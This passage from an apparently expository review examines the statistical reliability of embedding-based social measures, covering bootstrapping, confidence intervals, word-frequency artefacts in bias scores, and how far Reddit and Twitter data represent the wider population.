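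Removing rarely seen items can also bias a result. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, compared how strongly twentieth-century American texts associated Asian and white surnames with words for outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". Using only the most common Asian surnames exaggerated the association. They suggest this is because many of those names belonged to historical figures such as Mao, who are not typical of people with Asian surnames.

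Vallebueno and colleagues kept the rare surnames and calculated a margin of error for each embedding instead. Their method is for GloVe, a program that learns embeddings from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together. If the context vectors *c* are held fixed, finding the embedding of word *i* becomes an ordinary regression, in which the embedding's numbers are the coefficients that best predict the logs of the word's counts. The usual regression formula then gives the variance of the embedding:

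Var(*i*) = σᵢ² [Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) *c*ⱼ*c*ⱼᵀ]⁻¹

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times words *i* and *j* occur together, f gives less weight to pairs that rarely do, and σᵢ² is the size of the regression's errors. A rare word has few non-zero counts, so the sum in brackets is small and its inverse is large. In the same texts, "surgeon" and "dentist" were both among the words closest to "doctor", but the margins of error were too wide to show which was closer (*p* = 0.10).

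The method works only for words that co-occur with more distinct words than the embedding has dimensions. In a collection of New York Times articles, it could estimate a variance for 36% of words with 300-dimensional embeddings and 96% with 50-dimensional ones. It also doesn't apply to word2vec, so it can't provide margins of error for SocialVec.

### Retraining on resampled data

Bootstrapping works with any kind of embedding. The researcher builds a new training set by drawing items at random from the original, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some items appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher then trains new embeddings, recalculates the scores, and repeats the process many times. If a score changes a lot from one run to the next, it depends heavily on which items happened to be in the data.

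Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tried this with four ways of learning embeddings and six collections of text, including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. They trained 50 sets of embeddings in each of three settings:

- with the same documents in the same order, to measure the randomness of the program itself
- with the same documents in a random order
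- with a bootstrap sample of the documents.

Shuffling the documents added little variation, but bootstrapping added a good deal for most of the methods. For example, the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in embeddings trained on a US appeals court's opinions changed from run to run. A reader of one list might conclude that judges associated pregnancy with abortion and the viability of a fetus, while a reader of another might conclude that they associated it with prison and family visits. No word appeared in all seven printed lists. Variation was greater for smaller collections and for longer documents.

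Antoniak and Mimno conclude that small differences in cosine similarity are unreliable and recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples. In their talk on the paper, they suggest that about 20 are enough.

For SocialVec, the test would resample users, since everything in one person's follow list reflects the same person. An outlet that scored as Republican in 12 runs and Democratic in 8 should not get a party label. Lotan and Minkov don't report such a test. The journal version gives a training time of about five days and the preprint two weeks, so 20 runs on their computer would take between 100 and 280 days.

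Bootstrapping can disagree with Vallebueno and colleagues' method because the two measure different kinds of uncertainty. A rare word that is used the same way across many documents gets a similar embedding from every bootstrap sample, even though each embedding is based on little data. A word that is common in only a few documents has plenty of data, but its embedding may change when a sample leaves those documents out. The bootstrap is closer to what a researcher needs to generalise from 1.3 million sampled users to all American users.

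Resampled training sets also share many items, which can make embeddings look more stable than they are. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) found that measured stability rose consistently with the overlap between samples. Reports of stability therefore need to include the amount of overlap between training sets.

### How precise is a correlation from 30 outlets?

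Even if every score were exact, a correlation based on 30 outlets would depend on which 30 they were. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose sampling errors roughly follow a bell curve:

*z* = ½ log[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For SocialVec's correlation of 0.85 with the 2019 poll, *z* is 1.256 and the standard error is 1/√27, or 0.192. The 95% interval for *z* is 1.256 ± 1.96 × 0.192, which runs from 0.879 to 1.633. Converting these limits back gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.93. The same calculation for the other results gives:

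| 95% interval | SocialVec | Wikipedia2Vec | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 poll | 0.66 to 0.91 | −0.02 to 0.65 | −0.70 to 0.01 |
| 2019 poll | 0.71 to 0.93 | −0.10 to 0.59 | −0.65 to 0.11 |

SocialVec's intervals are wide, but they don't overlap with those of the other two sets. Both of Wikidata's intervals include zero, so its negative correlations are not good evidence that it ranks outlets backwards.

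These intervals are approximate. The formula is for Pearson correlation, and a common adjustment for rank correlation lowers the lower bound of the 0.71 to 0.93 interval to 0.67. The formula also assumes a random sample of outlets, but Pew Research Center (2020) chose them to cover television, print, radio and the internet, and took audience size into account. The intervals are therefore weak evidence of how well SocialVec would rank small local outlets.

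### Errors in the poll

Polls have sampling errors too, and random errors in either set of numbers usually lower the correlation between them. This effect is called attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of each set, meaning the share of the variation between outlets that is not random error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of poll)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, the scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the poll has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be about 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.76. Someone who treated the poll as exact would attribute the whole shortfall to the embeddings, even though the poll is less reliable than the scores.

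Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation if they know both reliabilities. To estimate the reliability of the scores, they could split the users into two random halves, train embeddings on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of scores from the full sample is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For the poll, they could start from the sampling errors, which Pew Research Center offers to supply on request for subgroups of its respondents.

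The correction is risky when the reliabilities are themselves rough estimates. If the observed correlation is 0.85, assuming reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 raises it to 1.00, implying that the scores and the poll agree perfectly apart from noise. The formula also assumes that the errors in the scores are unrelated to those in the poll. If an outlet's popularity, for example, pushes both errors in the same direction, the observed correlation can be higher than the true one, and the correction raises it further.

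## Can a score agree with outside data and still be an artefact of frequency?

Researchers use embeddings to learn about the contexts in which a word appears, but an embedding also depends on how often the word appears. If frequency is related to the outside data, a score can match a survey because it tracks frequency, even if it contains no information about the attitudes the survey measured. The clearest example is a study of racial prejudice in American metropolitan areas, where a score for bias against Black people seems to have depended largely on how rare Black names were in local tweets.

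### How frequency enters an embedding

Word2vec starts each word with random numbers and adjusts them every time the word appears. A rare word gets few adjustments, all from a handful of contexts. Common words get theirs from much the same broad mix of contexts, so their embeddings tend to move in the same direction. According to *FRAGE* (2018), common and rare words end up in different regions of the embedding space.

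In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) measured how word frequency affects cosine similarity. They learned embeddings from English Wikipedia, grouped the words by frequency, and averaged the similarity of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. Pairs of common words were the most similar on average in skip-gram, GloVe and FastText (a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words). In GloVe, two rare words also tended to be more similar to each other than a rare word was to a common one.

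An invented example shows how word frequency can affect a gender score. Suppose an embedding gives each word two numbers, the first reflecting gender and the second frequency. "He" is at (−1, 3) and "she" is at (1, 1), because "he" is more common. A common word with no gender association, at (0, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to "he" and 0.71 to "she", so it scores 0.24 towards the male side. A rare word with no gender association, at (0, −1), has similarities of −0.95 and −0.71, so it scores 0.24 towards the female side. If "he" were only as common as "she" and sat at (−1, 1), both words would score zero.

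### Shuffling Wikipedia

In real text, common words might score as male because writers use them more often in connection with men. Valentini and colleagues ruled out this explanation by putting all 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its associations, so "nurse" appeared near "she" only by chance. A sound gender score should average zero in the shuffled text, whatever the frequency of the words.

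For anchors, they used eight female words and eight male ones. "He" appears 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times. The eight male words together appear 24.8 million times, about three times as often as the female ones. Valentini and colleagues made five shuffled versions and averaged each word's scores across them, with these results:

| Method | Common words | Rare words |
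|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Strongly male | Slightly male |
| GloVe | Strongly male | Female |
| PMI | Slightly male | Slightly male |

In skip-gram and GloVe, male bias grew with word frequency and was large for words that appeared more than about 10,000 times. Only about 5% of the 222,144 words in the study were that common, but they include most of the words in everyday use. The PMI scores, which are based on counts of words occurring together, showed no clear trend with frequency. They leaned slightly male at all frequencies, and Valentini and colleagues suggest that bias scores reflect the greater number of male anchor words.

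The experiment shows that frequency can produce a gender score by itself, but not how much of a real score comes from frequency, because a program trained on shuffled text has almost nothing else to learn. In their companion study, Valentini and colleagues found that common and rare words were further apart in embeddings trained on shuffled text than in those trained on normal text. They also tried 78 combinations of training settings on shuffled text, and similarity depended on frequency in all of them.

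### Making "he" rarer

The companion study also tested the effect in ordinary text. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word appeared 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still appeared more than 3 million times. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences used "he" in the same kinds of context as before. They then scored more than 4,000 words using only "she" and "he" as anchors.

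GloVe scores changed the most. Common words moved towards whichever anchor was more common, and rare words moved towards the other one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, every word fell on the female side. With skip-gram, the method used in SocialVec, only the scores of very common words moved much.

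Scores for ethnicity (using "african" and "european") and wealth ("rich" and "poor") shifted in similar ways. But the most extreme version of the gender experiment used "she" over 300 times as often as "he". In unaltered Wikipedia text, "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she", so ordinary gender scores are unlikely to reverse this dramatically.

Names can be much less balanced in frequency than pronouns. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted first names in a reconstruction of the text used to train GPT-2, an early language model. The median white male name appeared 13,593 times, and the median Black female name appeared 1,034 times.

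### Black names and racial prejudice on Twitter

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, asked whether embeddings could show where in the United States prejudice is strongest. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 and matched them to 214 metropolitan areas, leaving out retweets because they wanted the residents' own words.

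Most areas had too few tweets to train good embeddings from scratch. Van Loon and colleagues therefore trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then produced each area's embeddings by continuing the training on 500,000 tweets from that area. They used WEAT to compare how close typically Black and typically white first names were to pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score meant more bias against Black people. They repeated the process five times and averaged the scores.

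They compared these scores with five outside measures:

- implicit bias, from people in each area who took the Implicit Association Test online
- explicit bias, meaning how much more warmly the same people said they felt towards white people than Black people
- racial resentment, from a survey of white residents
- opposition to affirmative action, from the same survey
- residential segregation, meaning the share of one group who would have to move home to end it.

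Each figure in the table below is the change in the outside measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the WEAT score. Without controls, this equals the Pearson correlation. An asterisk marks statistical significance (*p* < 0.05).

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
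| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Social and regional | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The score's correlation with implicit bias was significant and hardly changed with social and regional controls, including poverty, education, population and region. But it fell from 0.23 to 0.06 when van Loon and colleagues controlled for Black names' share of all uses of the test's names in local tweets. A researcher who had compared the score only with implicit bias, and used only the social and regional controls, might well have considered it valid.

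Their explanation has four steps:

1. Embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other.
2. Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, so common names end up nearer to pleasant words and rare names nearer to unpleasant words.
3. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in local tweets, so the WEAT score shows more bias against Black people.
4. The Black share of the population is also related to the outside measures.

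If this is right, the score would correlate with the outside measures even if people wrote about Black people the same way everywhere. Suppose the Black share of names correlates at *a* with the WEAT score and at *b* with an outside measure, and nothing else connects the score to that measure. The score and the measure will then correlate at *ab*, so two correlations of −0.48 would be enough to produce the 0.23 in the table.

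The minus signs in the table fit this explanation. Areas with higher WEAT scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation, which is the opposite of what a valid measure of prejudice should show. The results for resentment and affirmative action may differ from those for implicit and explicit bias because of who answered the questions. The averages for implicit and explicit bias include everyone who took the test, and Black people are less likely than white people to favour white people. An area with few Black residents could therefore have a high average just because few Black people took the test there. The figures for resentment and affirmative action cover only white people, so the number of Black respondents can't affect them.

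Implicit and explicit bias also correlated at 0.89 with each other across the areas, so matching both was not much stronger evidence than matching one.

### How strong is the explanation?

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations. Their evidence for this is good for implicit bias but weaker for some of the other measures. For segregation, the estimate was −0.12 with the social controls and stayed at −0.12 with the control for names. It lost statistical significance only because it became less precise. With 214 areas, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the remaining 0.10 for explicit bias is consistent with no relationship or with one nearly as strong as the original 0.23.

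The second step is the least certain. To support it, van Loon and colleagues cite research on the tendency of language to be positive. In an earlier version of that research, *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues collected about 5 million ratings of common words in ten languages, on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). The median word was above the neutral score of 5 in all 24 collections of text. This shows that common words are more often positive than negative, but not that they are more positive than rare words. Dodds and colleagues describe positivity as "strongly independent" of frequency. The average rating typically fell by only about 0.1 points over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking.

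Garcia and others reanalysed the English words and argued that positivity does rise with frequency. Dodds, Clark and colleagues objected in *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015) that the reanalysis used a list that left out many rarer words in an uncontrolled way. The rank correlation between frequency and positivity was 0.20 in that list, but close to zero among the 5,000 most common words in the same collection of books.

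Studies of other word lists also disagree. The correlation was 0.01 for the Dutch words in *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* and 0.06 for 2,902 Polish words in the *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)*. It was 0.31 for 150 short English words in *Emotional reactivity and perspective-taking in individuals with and without severe depressive symptoms*, but the researchers had chosen those words to evenly cover the range from negative to positive.

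Van Loon and colleagues' explanation requires only that the pleasant words in their test be more common on Twitter than the unpleasant ones, not that positivity rise with frequency across the whole language. They don't give these frequencies, but it would be easy to count them. A more direct test would be to delete tweets containing white names until Black names made up the same share in every area, then recalculate the scores. If the differences between areas disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence than a statistical control provides.

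### Which other results are at risk?

Word frequency can explain a weak correlation more easily than a strong one. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the gender scores of occupations and women's share of each occupation. To produce this alone, frequency would have to correlate at around 0.84 with both. This seems unlikely, since common occupation names include both mostly male and mostly female jobs. Garg and colleagues also used word2vec embeddings from Google News, in which Valentini and colleagues found a large male shift only among the 100 most common words.

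Frequency may still have shifted the scale's zero point. Garg and colleagues' historical scores leaned male even for gender-balanced occupations, perhaps partly because male words were more frequent. But the scores would also lean male if the texts contained more writing about men in these jobs than about women.

Comparisons between places, periods or groups are more vulnerable to frequency effects, because the frequency of the anchors or names can vary along with the thing being measured. For example, if newspapers wrote more about an immigrant group as it grew, the group's score could change even if newspapers described it the same way.

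*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) says that uneven frequencies often go unnoticed in gender tests because words such as "man" have counterparts that are about equally common. This is only roughly true, since "man" is 1.9 times as common as "woman" in Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia text. The 2019 paper also shows that someone could choose attribute words to get the WEAT result they wanted.

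### Mixed evidence from newer models

Van Loon and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan's study as consistent with their explanation, but its results vary a great deal. Wolfe and Caliskan tested four language models that give a word a different embedding in each context. For names most common among Asian, Black or Hispanic Americans, they calculated the rank correlation between a name's frequency and its closeness to pleasant words, using two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words:

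| Model | 25-word lists | 8-word lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| T5 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| XLNet | −0.14 | 0.02 |

The well-known result is the correlation of 0.49 for BERT, but it disappeared with the shorter lists, and most of the other correlations were close to zero. A 2022 erratum withdrew a different finding, about how names change between a model's layers, and did not affect these figures.

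*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that rare words have less varied embeddings. It also found that the names of North American and European countries appeared more distinct from each other than those of South American or African countries. A researcher could mistake this effect of frequency for evidence that writers see African countries as alike.

Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, scored common English words in five recent embedding models. In the BGE model, 86% of the 100 most common words were on the male side, compared with 54% of the 100,000 most common. But the proportion hardly changed with frequency in the Google and Microsoft models, and in OpenAI's model most words were on the female side at every level. Chuthamsatid and colleagues had no shuffled version for comparison, so the trend in BGE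 could be an artefact of frequency or reflect how people use common words.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that frequency still affects language models, but not that it creates false matches between bias scores and surveys. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that embeddings increasingly reflected words' frequency ranks during training. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence. The models tended to choose the more popular name, and popularity had a larger effect than race. If a comparison of Black and white names ignored popularity, its effect could therefore be mistaken for an effect of race.

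### Could follower counts do the same?

SocialVec learns from follow lists, so an account's follower count plays the role of a word's frequency. Obama had more followers than Trump, just as "he" is more common than "she". If follower counts affect these embeddings the way word frequency affects word embeddings, outlets with many followers could be placed closer to Obama and score as more Democratic. No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis on scores for Twitter accounts.

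The closest evidence comes from recommender systems, which learn embeddings for products or films from what people choose. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) found that the embeddings were arranged mainly by popularity. Training pulls a popular item towards the average user, because a wide variety of users choose it, and pulls a niche item towards its own small group of fans.

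However, the effect depends on how the program is trained. *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) compared training methods. With BPR, which trains a program to rank chosen items above others, popular items had high cosine similarity even to users who were not interested in them. In most other cases, cosine similarity separated relevant from irrelevant items whatever their popularity. SocialVec uses neither system's exact method, and it draws popular accounts more often as random examples, which should offset some of the effect.

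Follower counts are very unlikely to explain all of SocialVec's agreement with Pew's 2019 poll. For the whole correlation of 0.85 to come from popularity, follower counts would need correlations of about 0.92 with both the scores and the poll. Fox News alone makes that hard to believe, because it is both very popular and clearly Republican. But popularity could still have moved outlets near the middle from one side of zero to the other.

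Researchers could test whether popularity affects the scores by shuffling the follow lists. They would repeatedly pick two users and swap an account that one follows for an account that the other follows, avoiding duplicates. Each account would keep the same number of followers, and each user would follow the same number of accounts, but the links between politics and following would disappear. If popular outlets still scored as Democratic after retraining on the shuffled lists, the cause would have to be popularity.

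*Residual2Vec* (Kojaku, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) used a similar idea to improve embeddings of networks. Many programs explore a network by moving at random from one member to the next, so they visit well-connected members more often. Kojaku and colleagues used random networks as a baseline to remove such effects, and their embeddings got better at predicting missing links and finding groups.

### Remedies and their costs

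The simplest remedy is to choose anchors with similar frequencies. In the earlier example, this removed the false gender scores completely. Valentini and colleagues point out that it's hard to balance all the words in a long list. Matching frequencies may also mean giving up the best anchors, since "he" and "she" have no close substitutes.

*A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* compared names for native and non-native groups and checked that their frequencies were statistically similar. This check helps, but with short lists a statistical test can easily miss a large difference. Reporting the frequencies themselves is safer.

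Matching names is harder still in large language models, which store some names whole and build others from pieces. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note that a model may store "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". They compared 200 pairs of names matched on frequency, length, gender and race. The whole and split names still differed in how strongly the models linked them with words such as "excellent". Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, so frequency may still explain part of the difference.

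Researchers can also balance the text by deleting or duplicating sentences. To make "he" as rare as "she" in Wikipedia, they would have to delete about 70% of the uses of "he", along with everything else in those sentences. Duplicating sentences with "she" would keep all the text but give extra weight to whatever else those sentences contain.

PMI avoids most of the problem but misses indirect associations. It also has a slight male skew, which the significance tests in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* can't remove, and in a very large text even a small skew could be statistically significant. The margins of error that Vallebueno and colleagues calculate for GloVe embeddings have a similar limit. They show how uncertain a rare name's position is but don't correct a shift caused by the name's frequency.

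A baseline trained on shuffled text shows what score a word would get from frequency alone. It works with any embedding method but requires several extra rounds of training. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one would probably overcorrect, because frequency has more influence in shuffled text.

Some methods are designed to remove information about word frequency from embeddings. *FRAGE* uses adversarial training, in which a second program is trained to distinguish common words from rare ones while training adjusts the embeddings to make it fail. Van Loon and colleagues recommend such embeddings, though they did not test them on their own data. These methods could also remove information the researcher needs. If people mention a group less often because they look down on it, its low frequency is part of the prejudice the researcher wants to measure.

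Adding frequency as a statistical control is easy, since it needs only word counts, and it exposed the problem in van Loon and colleagues' study when a long list of social controls had not. But it too works best with many cases. With only 30 news outlets, a control for follower counts would make the estimate less precise, and a few very popular outlets could determine the result.

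## Does a score describe society or the platform it was learned from?

Besides word frequency, a score can also depend on who chooses to join a platform and what its design lets them do, so an embedding can capture users' behaviour accurately but represent the wider population poorly. Scores from one study of Reddit match some outside data very closely, but the relationship they show between age and politics is the reverse of that in the American electorate.

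### Placing Reddit's communities by their commenters

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2021) analysed the 5.1 billion comments that 34.7 million users posted there from 2005 to 2018. They learned an embedding of 150 numbers for each of the 10,006 communities with the most comments.

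The program learned from pairs of a community and a user, and did not use the text of the comments. Each comment produced one pair, so a person who commented ten times in a community contributed ten pairs. Communities get similar embeddings if similar people comment in them, just as SocialVec's entities do if similar people follow them.

To build each scale, Waller and Anderson chose two communities that differ mainly in one respect:

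- r/AskMen and r/AskWomen for gender
- r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups for age
- r/democrats and r/Conservative for partisanship.

A program then searched 100,060 pairs of neighbouring communities for the nine whose differences were most similar to that of the starting pair. For partisanship, one of the nine was r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters. The researchers averaged the ten differences and projected every community onto the result.

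This automatic search can pick pairs that differ in more than the intended trait. One partisan pair runs from r/lastweektonight, about John Oliver's television show, to r/CGPGrey, about a maker of educational YouTube videos. Their audiences may well differ in age as much as in politics.

### How strong are the outside checks?

Waller and Anderson compared their scores with several kinds of information:

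| Scale | Communities | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Occupations, such as r/Carpentry | Share of women in the occupation, 2018 | 0.89 |
| Age | Universities and their cities | Which of the two it is | 0.91 |
| Partisanship | 32 left-wing and 18 right-wing communities | Leaning stated in the community's description | 0.92 |
| Partisanship | Cities | Republican lead in the 2016 presidential election | 0.39 |
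| Affluence | Cities | Median household income | 0.39 |

(Their description of the methods gives the correlation with the 2016 vote as 0.42.)

The three high correlations don't mean the same thing. The gender check uses percentages from a national survey, so it tests whether the scores put occupations in roughly the right order along the whole scale. The checks on universities and on declared leanings only test whether the scores separate two groups. In that case, the correlation follows from the gap between the groups:

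*r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 1/(*pq*))

where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and *p* and *q* are the shares of communities in each group. For the declared leanings, *d* is 4.89 and the shares are 0.64 and 0.36, which gives 0.92. This is a very clear separation, but it doesn't show whether the scores can tell a moderate left-wing community from a radical one.

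The check on declared leanings was also fairly easy to pass. Waller and Anderson searched community descriptions for words such as "democrat" and "trump", found 125 communities, and left out the 75 whose leaning was unclear. They don't mention excluding the communities that define the scale, and some of those fit the search, such as r/askhillarysupporters, whose description mentions Hillary Clinton. A community that helps define one pole is almost certain to score near it.

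The age check has a similar weakness. The researchers chose the training settings by testing how well each version of the embeddings solved analogies, including ones that match universities to their cities. They therefore selected embeddings in which universities differ consistently from cities, then used that difference to check the age scale. This makes a high correlation more likely, though not guaranteed. The check also assumes that university communities have younger members, but nobody measured the members' ages.

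The comparison with the 2016 vote is the most independent test of the partisan scale, because the vote counts don't come from Reddit. It is also a much harder test, because people use a city's community to discuss restaurants and traffic as well as politics, and those who comment may have little in common with the city's voters. City communities are probably also very similar to each other, and a narrow spread of scores lowers a correlation, as it did with Joseph and Morgan's scores for race. The correlation of 0.39 means that the scores account for about 15% of the variation in the vote, so they contain some information about how cities vote but can't replace an election result.

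### Older communities on the left

After these checks, Waller and Anderson compared the scales with each other and found that communities on the masculine side tended to be further right (a correlation of −0.29 between the gender and partisan scores). This matches the 2016 election, in which men favoured Trump by 52% to 41% and women favoured Clinton by 54% to 39%.

The relationship between age and politics in the scores was the reverse of that among voters in the 2016 US presidential election. Communities with older scores tended to be on the left and those with younger scores on the right, with a correlation of −0.37. Among left-wing communities, 38.5% were older and 2.1% were younger, while among right-wing ones, 2.9% were older and 26.1% were younger. In the election, voters aged 18 to 29 favoured Clinton by 58% to 28%, and those aged 65 and over favoured Trump by 53% to 44%.

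Someone who treated Reddit as a sample of the country would get the relationship between age and party backwards. The scales had passed every outside check, but none of those checks had tested age and party together.

The pattern may be accurate for Reddit, where right-wing communities could have younger commenters than left-wing ones. Waller and Anderson point out that the pattern fits earlier observations that the online "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, was relatively young.

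Selection could explain how such a fact arises. In this invented example, nobody's views change, but people differ in how likely they are to join a platform:

| | Young, left | Young, right | Older, left | Older, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Share who join | 10% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Users | 60 | 80 | 20 | 12 |

In the population, 40% of young people and 60% of older people are on the right, but among users the figures are 57% and 38%. This reversal can only happen if joining depends on the combination of age and politics, for example because older conservatives are especially unlikely to use the site. If young people were five times as likely as older people to join, regardless of politics, users would be younger than the population, but 40% of young users and 60% of older users would still be on the right.

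A survey of Reddit users' ages and votes would test this directly. It might also show that the reversal holds between communities but not between individual users. Waller and Anderson's correlation counts every community once, whatever its size, so many small communities with young, right-leaning commenters could produce the reversal even if most young users leaned left.

Many of the pairs behind the age scale contrast teenagers with adults, as in r/teenrelationships and r/relationship_advice. The scale may therefore be a poor measure of the difference between people of 35 and people of 70, which is a large part of the age gap in elections. Many of the teenagers at the young end also couldn't vote.

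The choice of seed communities is another possible cause. Waller and Anderson rebuilt the scales from different seed pairs. With a new age scale, based on r/AskMen and r/AskMenOver30, the correlation between age and partisanship was −0.33, close to the original. With a new partisan scale, based on r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald, it was only −0.13. They describe the results as similar, and both correlations are still negative, but with the new partisan scale the variation shared by age and partisanship fell from about 14% to less than 2%.

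The two partisan scales have a correlation of only 0.55. Waller and Anderson suggest that this is because Trump's online supporters behaved differently from traditional Republicans. But if a young alt-right were the main cause of the reversal, we might expect a scale built around Trump to show it more strongly, not less. However, the left-hand communities of the new scale include r/SandersForPresident, and Bernie Sanders was especially popular with young people, which would weaken any link between youth and the right.

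On this evidence, Reddit communities with younger scores probably did have some tendency to lean right, but the strength of that tendency depends heavily on how "right" is defined. This is no reason to doubt the election figures.

### Associations are not identities

Waller and Anderson warn that their scores measure social associations, not the characteristics of individuals. A community's gender score reflects how closely it is associated with masculinity and femininity as people express them on Reddit. The score doesn't estimate how many of the community's members are women. Its correlation of 0.89 with employment data shows only that occupations with more women tend to have communities with more feminine scores.

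The same caution applies to politics. The communities r/progressive and r/LesbianGamers score 4.0 and 2.2 standard deviations to the left of the average. To distinguish them, Waller and Anderson calculated a second score, which adds the embeddings of each pair instead of subtracting them. This score measures closeness to both political poles. It is high for r/progressive and below average for r/LesbianGamers, whose members talk about games.

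By this second score, only 553 of the 10,006 communities are political. Most of the "right-wing" communities in the correlation with age are therefore about something other than politics, but their commenters resemble those of conservative communities. Recalculating the correlation for the 553 political communities alone would show whether younger people on Reddit join right-wing political communities or only communities for hobbies that right-wing users share.

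### A skewed platform can still rank places correctly

A platform can give useful rankings even if its users differ from the population. In *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. They scored each person by averaging the ratings of the outlets that person retweeted, rather than by using embeddings. The ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and ran from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right). For each state, they then divided the number of left-leaning users by the number of right-leaning ones.

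Across the 50 states, this ratio correlated at 0.84 with Biden's lead over Trump. The cut-off that best separated the two candidates' states was about 2.88 left-leaning users for each right-leaning one. It classified 46 states correctly, and the four errors were Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and New Hampshire, all of which Biden won. Of the 29 states below the cut-off, 25 voted for Trump. A state with two left-leaning users for each right-leaning one therefore very likely voted for Trump.

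Using a ratio of 1 as the dividing line would have badly overestimated Biden's support. The cut-off may be high because Twitter attracted more people from the left than from the right, or because people on the left posted more about the election. It could also be high because the ratings put widely shared outlets such as CNN to the left of centre. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, because it depends only on differences between states.

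This result is much stronger than the correlation of 0.39 for Reddit's city communities, but the tests were different. Retweeting election news is a political act, whereas commenting in a city's community often isn't. States are also larger than cities, so individual oddities are more likely to average out. Li, Wan and colleagues could place only the small minority of users who gave a recognisable location in their profiles, and these users may not be typical.

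They also tried to predict each state's result from the kinds of outlet that different groups of users retweeted. A model with seven of these patterns accounted for 83% of the variation among the 38 states used to build it. When they repeatedly built models on some states and tested them on others, the average was only 45%. The 45% figure better indicates how well such a model would work on new data. The simple ratio had the advantage that they adjusted only its cut-off to fit the vote.

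### What does a follow, comment or retweet express?

An embedding records actions, and the same action can have different meanings. Lotan and Minkov treat a follow as a sign of someone's interests and preferences, including their politics. This is reasonable on average, but following an account takes almost no effort and may only mean that someone wants to see what it posts.

Comments are even more ambiguous, because people also comment to disagree. *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* treats upvotes and downvotes as signs of approval and disapproval, but it treats a comment only as an interaction, which can link supporters of opposing candidates. In Waller and Anderson's data, a Democrat who regularly argues with people in r/Conservative moves that community's embedding towards the left-wing communities where they also comment. The partisan scale still works, presumably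 because most people spend more time among those they agree with.

Retweets are closer to endorsements. Li, Wan and colleagues checked this for quote tweets, in which people add their own words to someone else's post. They examined 100,000 and found that 13% clearly opposed the original post. Quote tweets made up 6.8% of their data, so clearly opposing ones were about 0.9% of the total.

The Spanish news site Menéame lets researchers measure disapproval directly, because its users can vote stories up or down. The site's guidelines reserve negative votes for spam and rule violations, but people mostly use them to show dislike. Candellone, Babul and colleagues (2025) collected 1.87 million votes on stories from December 2022 to August 2023 for *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization*. They scored news outlets twice, once from positive votes alone and once with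 a method that also moves an outlet away from users who vote against its stories.

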